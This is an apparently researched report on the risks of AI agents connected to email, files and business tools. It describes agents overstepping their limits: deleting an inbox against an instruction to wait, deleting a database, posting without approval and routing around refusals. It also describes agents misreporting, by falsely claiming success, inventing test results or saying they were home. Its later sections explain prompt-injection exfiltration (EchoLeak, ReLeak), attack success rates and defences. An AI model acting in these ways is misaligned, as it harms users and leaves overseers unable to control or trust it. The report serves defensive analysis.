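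Even a refusal may not have the intended effect. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits. If the clerk refuses an email to Harlow, the reason may be the address, the wording or the decision to contact Harlow at all. The assistant can't tell which from a plain "no", so it might reasonably rewrite the email and try again.

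Accident reports contain the same problems. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effects clear, with a few reports involving both.

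In one example of an unclear request, a user wants to replace one word in a file, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to run a dense script that checks for the file, edits it and searches for the result. The user approves the script and tells Codex not to ask about that editing command again. The script includes the file's name, but the user has to understand the code to know what it will do to the file.

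The 290 reports don't show how often such accidents happen, since people rarely post about sessions that went well. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's mistakes contributed to 168 of the reports and weaknesses in the software around it to 218, so the reports don't show that users are mainly to blame. A user who approves a misleading request usually does so after a series of other failures.

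### Requests for standing permission

Some people ask for fewer confirmation requests. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm every change to page properties in Notion. The user maintains a list of project tasks there and often has ChatGPT update their status, goals and time estimates. The post suggests several forms of standing permission:

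- always allowing one particular action for one connector;
- always allowing updates to selected databases or pages;
- allowing bulk updates for the next 30 minutes;
- asking only before destructive actions.

This is one user's experience, but the request is reasonable. Someone who has approved the same kind of update many times is unlikely to learn anything from another confirmation prompt, and may come to approve important ones out of habit.

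The suggestions differ a lot in risk. Permission to update one database for half an hour limits both what the assistant can change and how long the permission lasts if no one remembers to revoke it. "Asking only before destructive actions" gives the assistant much broader permission and depends on someone classifying actions correctly, which is hard when a simple status change can trigger an email to a customer.

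An assistant could learn from past approvals instead of making users write rules. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating approvals as preferences, because people may click "allow" when they are tired or have a deadline. Yan suggests having the software propose a narrow rule, such as one covering messages to a single recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. This is safer than a broad rule, but if users also confirm the rule without reading it, one click will approve many future actions.

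Permissions also tend to accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found only two with any way to narrow what an agent could reach. Users widen the agent's permissions each time they click "always allow", and they seldom have a reason to go back and remove them. An expiry time, like the forum user's 30 minutes, would remove old permissions even if everyone forgot about them.

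### Should people approve each action?

The main argument for asking users to approve each action is that they often know things the model can't infer, such as whether "Sort out the Harlow invoice" includes disputing the amount. Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable model wouldn't solve this, because only the user has the missing information. They also point out that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a second model that checks it.

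The best evidence for this position is Yan's experiment, in which people who had to approve each action blocked the most overreach. Approval also comes before the action, which matters for emails and payments because they are hard to undo.

People can approve harmful actions even when they have the information to recognize them. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and even Yan's most successful group let through 40% of the overreach. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits when its agents work without interruption, but its evidence about fatigue is hard to dismiss.

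Wang and colleagues agree that the current system works badly and that users become "OK-button machines". They propose asking less often and more usefully. They compare confirmation requests to early browser security warnings, which most people ignored. More people heeded those warnings after researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Hossain and colleagues' results lend this approach some support, although their better screens took more time.

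*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one way to request confirmation less often. A model reviews each proposed action, and the user must approve those that are irreversible or potentially harmful. Typing sensitive information into a website requires approval, but entering an ordinary search query doesn't. Unclear cases should also go to the user. This spares people many trivial decisions, but the remaining ones still depend on how carefully users read the requests.

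Wang and colleagues also cite companies' design choices. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products asked for the user's approval during a task, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. These choices were not strong evidence that approval works, because companies also use it to copy one another and to show that the user agreed. The evidence became weaker in August, when Anthropic made checking by a model the default for many Claude Code users.

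### Should people approve a plan?

An agent can instead describe the whole task before it starts and ask once. People seem to take plans more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan comes when the user is already thinking about the task, and it describes the task in terms of goals instead of commands.

The 39% doesn't measure U, however, because nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans. Users may have rejected many plans as incomplete or clumsy and asked for a better version. Rejecting those plans is useful, but someone who notices a poor approach could still miss a harmful detail.

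A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. The clerk might approve "find the unpaid invoice and tell Harlow we will pay on Friday", and the assistant might then find a message suggesting that a colleague has already paid. In the auditor example, a plan to send the summary totals would have been acceptable, but the agent put something else in the file. To protect the user, software would have to compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent if they no longer matched.

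Checkpoints during the task could help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For the Harlow email, a natural checkpoint would come after the assistant identifies the invoice and before it drafts the message, when the clerk could still correct the invoice number.

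### Should people watch and interrupt?

Supporters of watching agents can cite the behavior of experienced users, who let Claude Code approve more of its own actions but also interrupt it more. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

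Still, most interruptions don't seem to be about preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 40.2% of respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

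A person watching an agent needs time to react. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but an email takes about a second to send, so a clerk would have to interrupt before the assistant called the tool. Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. One safety researcher's agent kept deleting messages from her inbox after she told it to stop.

The agent can share some of the work of oversight by pausing to ask questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People may find these questions easier to take seriously than routine requests for confirmation, because each arises from a specific doubt. But an agent has no reason to ask when it is confident and wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moment.

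These methods suit different parts of the same job. The clerk could approve a short plan, let the assistant search and draft without interruption, and then confirm the email with the November reminder and any payment record shown beside it. After approving the plan, the clerk would get one request about an irreversible action instead of four about a mixture of reading and writing. The check would still depend on the clerk opening the reminder and any payment record.

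Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's changes until the user can review them all at once. They built a file system that keeps the original files intact while the agent works, shows it the effects of each command and lets it undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer user decisions than the usual arrangement, and agents succeeded just as often.

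A similar approach could work for documents, calendars and customer records if the source system can store proposed changes separately. Email already has a drafts folder for this. But reviewing changes later can't undo a disclosure, such as an assistant reading a password and passing it on, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. The final review also helps only if someone reads it, and people may pay no more attention to a list of 200 changed customer records at the end of the day than to 200 separate requests.

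## Mistakes made without an attacker

A connected assistant can email the wrong supplier or delete the wrong files even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Such mistakes fall into four kinds, though one incident may involve several. The examples on the right come from the 290 public reports about coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected:

| Kind of failure | In the clerk's office | In a public report |
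|---|---|---|
| Misreading the request | The clerk writes "Sort out the Harlow invoice", meaning "pay it", and the assistant disputes the amount | A user asked an agent to archive files, and it deleted them |
| Picking the wrong target | The assistant promises to pay invoice 2071, which the company paid in October | An agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is also shorthand for that directory |
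| Exceeding the request | The assistant emails Harlow as asked, then changes the due date in the accounts | A user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code |
| Reporting success wrongly | The email fails to send, but the assistant tells the clerk that Harlow has been informed | An agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file |

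These mistakes have different remedies. If the assistant presents a short plan, the user can spot a misreading before any work starts. A confirmation request that names the invoice and the recipient can help the user notice a wrong target. Removing tools limits how far an assistant can exceed a request. To catch a false report, the user has to check the Sent folder instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

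The agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 of the reports and went beyond the scope of the task in 50. In the reports that recorded its reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results. These are shares of reported accidents, not failure rates, but they are a reason not to treat an agent's silence as evidence that a task went well.

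Consumer products have similar problems. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal company posts about Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026. According to the posts, Muse gave users made-up information about purchases and sent them chats that seemed to be meant for other people.

It isn't always clear whether an assistant has overstepped its permissions. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle buyers' messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace, and gave it his address as the pickup location. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Muse accepted a lower price and sent a buyer the address. When the buyer messaged from outside the building, it replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating,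 and Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Robb's instructions arguably covered giving a buyer the address, which is a normal part of arranging a pickup, but they can't have covered falsely saying that he was at home.

### An agent deletes a safety researcher's email

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home. For weeks it had sorted a test inbox without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, which was larger, and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

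The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) described screenshots of it running a command to trash everything from before February 15 except messages on a keep list. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, but couldn't stop it from there. She ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. TechBriefly put the loss at more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

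Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to compaction. When a long session fills the model's context window, the agent's software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. That version omitted Yue's instruction to wait. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of success there did not show how the agent would behave after it.

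Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had no software that would block deletions she hadn't approved, and no way to stop the agent from her phone. The damage was probably reversible, because the command moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

### An executive's bank balance appears in Slack

The second case involves Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor who had connected Grok Bot, a set of agents made by Elon Musk's AI company, to a bank account and to his company's Slack. Tangermann (2026) reported on October 7, in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, that a bot had posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name in a channel for the company's executives. The post gave his personal bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending.

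The report may have been accurate, but it went to the wrong place. The bots could read the account and post in Slack, and nothing kept the account information out of Slack. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, traced the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. xAI, which makes the product, advertises that its bots can message one another and share context. According to *Grok Bot explained*, a blog post by eesel AI, another software vendor, the documentation tells users to treat any login on that computer as available to every bot. Assigning personal finances to one bot and company messages to another therefore doesn't reliably keep the information separate.

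According to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), the bots stop for approval before they send or publish anything. That step would have protected Mac only if it applied to Slack posts, the approval request showed the channel's name, and someone read it. When Mac complained, the bot offered to delete the message if it was still there. Deleting it would keep more people from reading it, but the executives had already seen the balances.

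### Advice on an internal forum exposes data at Meta

In 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, according to Landymore, who cited reporting by The Information and The Verge. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval, gentic.news reports. Someone followed the advice, which helped to expose sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it.

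The agent had exceeded the request by posting, and its advice was also wrong. An approval step before posting would have given the engineer a chance to read the advice. The company could also have required someone to review the resulting change before it took effect. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, until the access limits were restored, and employees may have read some of the data in that time. CFOtech Australia reported Meta's statement that it had contained the problem and that the data had not leaked outside the company.

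### Why "confirm first" didn't hold

Yue's instruction was a request to the model, held in the context window alongside the emails and everything else. It worked only as long as it stayed there and the model followed it. If a tool is blocked instead, the host or the source system rejects the call, whatever the model has read, forgotten or decided. Yan also concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

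In 38 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent had an instruction in its context window and ignored it. In another 28, the instruction had dropped out of the context window. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help only with the first problem. The agent's software could address the second by reinserting standing instructions after each compaction, though the model could still ignore them.

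After the buyer's visit, Robb told his agent, Muse, to stop sharing his address. He asked friends to test it, and Muse shared the address again. He could have enforced the rule by removing the address from everything Muse could read.

Written rules can fail in business systems too. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes how Cursor, a coding tool running on Claude, deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS's founder, who was watching, couldn't stop it. Cursor later quoted a rule in its instructions against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but the rule didn't prevent the deletion. A database login without permission to delete would have prevented it.

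A block also has to cover every route to the same result. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent could get around a limit on its built-in tools by running commands in a shell, a program that can run almost anything on the computer. Blocking one deletion command in OpenClaw might therefore have achieved little. Yue could instead have connected the mailbox with the scope `gmail.readonly`. Google would then have rejected any request to trash a message, but the agent could still have searched the inbox and suggested what to delete, which was all she had asked for.

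Requiring the agent to get approval before it acts is a weaker safeguard than removing its access, because people approve many harmful requests. But the agent would at least have had to ask before starting the 200 deletions.

### How reliably agents finish office tasks

Incidents show how connected agents fail, but not how often. Researchers measure that by giving agents tasks in real or simulated office programs and checking the final state of each program. Three such tests give a picture of 2024 and 2025:

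- *TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software company, with 175 tasks and colleagues the agent could message. The best agent at launch completed 24% of the tasks.
- *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested work in customer databases. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when one message contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask for missing details.
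- *The Tool Decathlon* (Li and colleagues, 2025), also known as Toolathlon, connected agents to 32 programs, including Google Calendar and Notion. The best model finished 38.6% of 108 tasks, taking about 20 rounds of tool calls on average.

AI companies have replaced those models several times since, so the scores are now history and probably understate what current assistants can do.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

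Agents that rarely make a mistake on any one step can still fail many long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

probability that all n steps succeed = pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that succeeds on 99% of steps would fail almost one 20-step task in five. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed on about 99.7% of steps. The best Toolathlon score, 38.6% over about 20 rounds, corresponds to a success rate of roughly 95% per round.

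Errors cluster in the harder tasks, though, so they aren't really independent. Suppose that 80% of an office's tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and 20% are hard, with 79%, perhaps because they depend on a badly described tool. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes about 66% of its 20-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if every step had a 95% chance of success. Nearly all the hard tasks fail. The company could find out which these are and leave them to people, which wouldn't work if errors were random.

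One error can also cause others. If the assistant opens the wrong invoice in the second step of a four-step task, the draft and the email will also be wrong. The server's log will still show four successful calls, because each tool carried out its call correctly. Counting failed calls therefore understates the number of failed tasks.

Checking can change the result considerably. If the agent or its software catches and corrects a share d of errors before they matter, then

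success per step after checking = p + (1 − p)d.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time on its first attempt, correcting 80% of its errors would raise its success rate per step to 99%. Its success rate on a 20-step task would rise from 36% to 82%, even if its first attempts were no better.

The value of d depends on whether the error leaves a visible sign. A rejected call produces an error message that the agent can act on, but nothing in the mailbox shows that the company has already paid invoice 2093.

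Asking the model to review its own work may not help much, because a second run may repeat the same misreading. Two matching answers are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem. Outside evidence is more useful. In Zhong and colleagues' file system, for example, a record of each command's effects let agents undo most of the hidden damage.

An agent also has to notice a mistake in time to correct it. It can fix a wrong recipient while the email is still a draft, but not after sending it. A good place for a check that takes a lot of time or computation is therefore just before the first step that nobody can undo.

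### What limits the damage

Some programs give people a second chance after a mistake, and others put a ceiling on the loss:

| Safeguard | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Wrong messages, as long as nobody sends them | Someone sends the draft without reading it |
| Trash folder | Deleted messages and files | The agent empties the trash, or nobody notices before the time limit |
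| Version history | Overwritten documents and records | The program stores only the current version, or people have made later edits they want to keep |
| Delayed sending | Wrong messages that someone notices during the delay | Nobody is watching |
| Spending limit | The total amount lost | The limit covers each payment but not the number of payments |

Whether a program's safeguards against mistakes apply can depend on how the agent connects to it. Gmail lets a user cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after clicking "Send", but only in Gmail's own interface. A message that a connector sends through the API may leave immediately. A company that wants a delay needs a connector or mail system that provides one.

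Google's `gmail.modify` scope allows a program to move messages to the trash but not to delete them permanently. Permanent deletion requires a broader scope, so an administrator who refuses that scope can still reverse most deletions. Restoring the messages may still be tedious. If the trash already held mail that the user had deleted on purpose, someone needs a record of the agent's actions to identify which messages it deleted.

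Delays and undo buttons suit mistakes that people spot quickly. In Zhong and colleagues' reports that recorded when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83%, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. Office errors may take longer to notice, because a deleted program usually stops working, while a wrong payment date goes unnoticed until the supplier complains.

Spending limits can contain a mistake even if nobody notices it. The team at T54, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that better models can make failures less likely but can't eliminate them, and that a single failure can cause an immediate loss when an agent controls money. The team says that without a way to limit losses, people sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks.

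A spending limit on an agent has to apply to its total spending. If a company gives an agent a card with a limit of $100 per payment, 50 mistaken payments could cost the company $5,000. With a limit of $500 a month, it can't lose more than $500 in a month, whatever the model does. But staff will sometimes have to make a large legitimate payment themselves.

The number of messages an agent can send also needs a cap. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to Apple's iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. A limit of 20 messages an hour would have given Boyd time to disconnect the agent, though it would not have prevented the first mistake.

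In some cases none of these safeguards exists. Of Zhong and colleagues' reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40% described permanent loss. In 23% the user lost all the affected data, for example because there was no backup, and in 17% only part of it. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort. Backups would have saved much of the lost data, but they don't help when an agent discloses information. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, but Mac can't make his colleagues forget what they learned about his finances, and Robb can't easily change where he lives.

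## Hostile instructions hidden in emails and documents

An assistant can email the wrong person by mistake or because an outsider has manipulated it. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in material that the assistant will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a stranger's email could get a clerk's assistant to forward a contract.

### One stream of text

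A mailbox program keeps its commands separate from the emails it stores, so no sentence in an email can make it delete a folder. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the retrieved emails as one sequence. Hosts mark where each part begins, and AI companies train models to give the user's words priority, but models learn this from examples and may not apply it to unfamiliar cases. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison's explanation that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", so models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

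Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it much less useful. Harlow's reminder asks the company to pay by a certain date and quote the invoice number, and the clerk may want the assistant to do both. The model therefore must work out which requests in an email the clerk would want it to act on.

Connectors make hidden instructions more dangerous in two ways. First, they expose the assistant to more text from outsiders. Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in the mailbox, and the assistant may retrieve it later while answering an unrelated question. Outsiders can also get text into shared documents, calendar invitations and customer enquiries. Second, connectors give the assistant authority that an attacker can misuse. A hostile web page can lead a chatbot without connectors to give a misleading answer, but that chatbot can't search a mailbox or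 forward a contract.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The assistant can read private data.
- It also reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has a way to send information out to the attacker.

The theft requires all three in the same session, so removing any one of them prevents it. Phoenix, in *The Lethal Trifecta*, calls any two of the three "survivable". A company can therefore choose the condition that the job needs least:

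| What the assistant can use | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mailbox, for reading and sending | Past correspondence | Incoming email | Sending email | The way out: the assistant saves drafts and the clerk sends them |
| The company's file store and a web browser | Contracts and price lists | Web pages | Requests to websites, which can carry data | The private data: the assistant browses in a session without the file store |
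| A customer database, a public enquiry form and outgoing email | Customer records | Enquiries from strangers | Sending email | The outsiders' text: staff read the enquiries, and the assistant sees only what staff have written |

The mailbox is the hardest case because a single connector meets all three conditions. The clerk needs old correspondence and incoming email, so the assistant's ability to send has to be removed. In the second case, blocking the browser would also work, but the clerk would lose web research. In the third, the company wants the assistant to email customers about their renewals, which requires the records and the sending tool but not the enquiries.

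Each of these fixes works by removing a condition the attack needs, so it fails if something restores that condition. The clerk may send a draft without reading it. An assistant with a memory feature may carry details from a session with the file store into one with the browser. A salesperson may paste a stranger's enquiry into the notes field of a customer record.

Stopping leaks also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A hostile email might still lead the clerk's assistant to change Harlow's bank details.

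### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The best-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported a flaw they called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could use one email to extract any data in Copilot's context, without any specific action by the user. Willison described it as a longer version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, with all three conditions present. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11, when the researchers published their report. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

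A different flaw, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. It could expose emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and one-time login codes, but only if the victim clicked a link, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026).

On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak disclosed three more flaws in Copilot that required no click. The team now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In each case, a hostile email could sit unopened in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved it. Confidential data could then leave by one of three exits:

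| Exit | When Microsoft closed it |
|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment | September 17, 2026 |
| Documents that Copilot created | November 11, 2026 |
| Images in Copilot's answers | November 15, 2026 |

The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to close the first exit and 12 to 16 weeks to close the last. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no attacker who used the flaws, but an attack could have gone unnoticed because the victim would have had little to notice beyond an unread email.

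Copilot's features for displaying images, creating files and running code could all carry data out, though none of them is a tool for sending messages. An administrator who had limited Copilot to saving drafts would therefore still have been exposed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the code environment, but the block failed. Customers can remove a sending tool themselves, but they depend on the assistant's maker to find and close routes like these.

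The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft's filters for hostile instructions stopped none of the three attacks. However, researchers found these flaws before any known attacker did, and Microsoft fixed them before the details became public.

### What happened at Binance

Confirmed harm is harder to find than flaws. In the largest theft covered here that involved a hijacked AI tool, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, but the published account contains no evidence of prompt injection.

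Binance's report, published on November 3, describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who else worked on the team. In September, they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview that included a coding test containing malware.

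According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), on October 20 the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

Attackers who already control an employee's computer can give the AI tool orders as if they were the employee, so they don't need to hide instructions in a document. The case therefore resembles the theft of Drift's tokens more than it resembles EchoLeak. Narrower permissions for the tool might have helped, but even a model that resisted every hidden instruction might not have.

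Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of Binance's own AI, and that no other step needed a model. Binance hasn't explained in detail what the tool did. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) cautions that the account is preliminary and still subject to independent review. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

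### How often attacks succeed

AI companies and outside testers measure how well a model resists hidden instructions by running many attacks against it in simulated tasks. The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate, because an attacker who fails once can try again.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test has 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as send out private data or move money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked against several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once:

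| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | | | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | | | 24% to 53% |

Fable 5.1 did even better in tool use, the category closest to connectors, with an attack success rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks came in scenarios where the agent controlled a computer through its screen (4.1%). In all, only 5 of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack, so the exact rate is uncertain.

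Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's defences against prompt injection, so the finished products may do better. The other companies' models may or may not have had such defences. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instruction.

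Results from different dates are hard to compare. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5's attack success rate in Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, probably because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

### Why a rate of 0.1% can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

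chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice the chance rises more slowly, because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. The formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 63%, which still makes the attacker more likely to succeed than fail.

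Email makes it cheap to repeat an attack across many people. Suppose an attacker sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 people whose assistants resist as well as Fable 5.1. If p is 0.1%, then

expected number of successes = 100,000 × 0.001 = 100.

It makes no difference to the attacker which 100 people fall victim, but it matters to each victim's employer. If the attacker sends everyone 15 different emails, a 1.0% success rate would give about 1,000 successes.

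These figures could be far too high for a typical attacker, whose attacks would be less effective than the ones Gray Swan selected and would have to get past spam filters. Successes also wouldn't be spread evenly across mailings. Assistants built on the same model tend to respond alike to the same text, so most mass mailings might fail everywhere while an occasional one works on a large share of its targets. This wouldn't change the average success rate, but a company couldn't rely on seeing a few small incidents before a large one.

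Attackers can also improve their attacks before sending them. In another of Gray Swan's tests, software trained against earlier Claude models made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without a filter, 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the exact task and could be detected on any attempt. But anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on their own mailbox.

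A company also can't assume that a model that resists attacks in one kind of work will resist them in another. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

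### What the defences achieve and cost

**Training the model** to resist hidden instructions is the least intrusive defence, since users don't have to change anything. It accounts for much of the difference between the models above, but it can't guarantee protection against an attack that nobody has tried. Too much of this training could also make an assistant ignore requests that the clerk wants it to act on.

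**Filtering inputs** means checking retrieved text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filter looks for content that resembles an injected instruction. In the test with 200 attempts per scenario, it had these effects on models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Successful attempts without the filter | With the filter | Scenarios breached without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
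| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but a persistent attacker still got through in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 in this test but better in Gray Swan's other one, so it isn't clear which model is harder to attack.

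A filter can also block legitimate email, because suppliers' messages often contain instructions such as "please forward this to your finance team". A strict filter would hold up many of these messages, but loosening it would let more attacks through.

Anthropic combines its filter with the check on outgoing actions in Claude's Auto mode, so an attack has to get past both. If the two failed independently, a filter that missed 20% of attacks and an action check that missed 10% would together let 2% through. But they may not fail independently, because an attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the clerk's request could defeat both. Most of the action check's known misses were harmful actions that it misclassified as approved by the user.

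**Closing the routes by which data can leave** works however the hostile text is worded. The maker can stop an assistant from loading outside images or contacting unapproved websites, and an administrator can remove the sending tool or limit it to approved recipients. But these restrictions also remove useful features. An assistant that can't contact unfamiliar websites, for example, is of little use for researching a new supplier. ReLeak also shows how easily a maker can miss one of these routes, and each new feature may add another.

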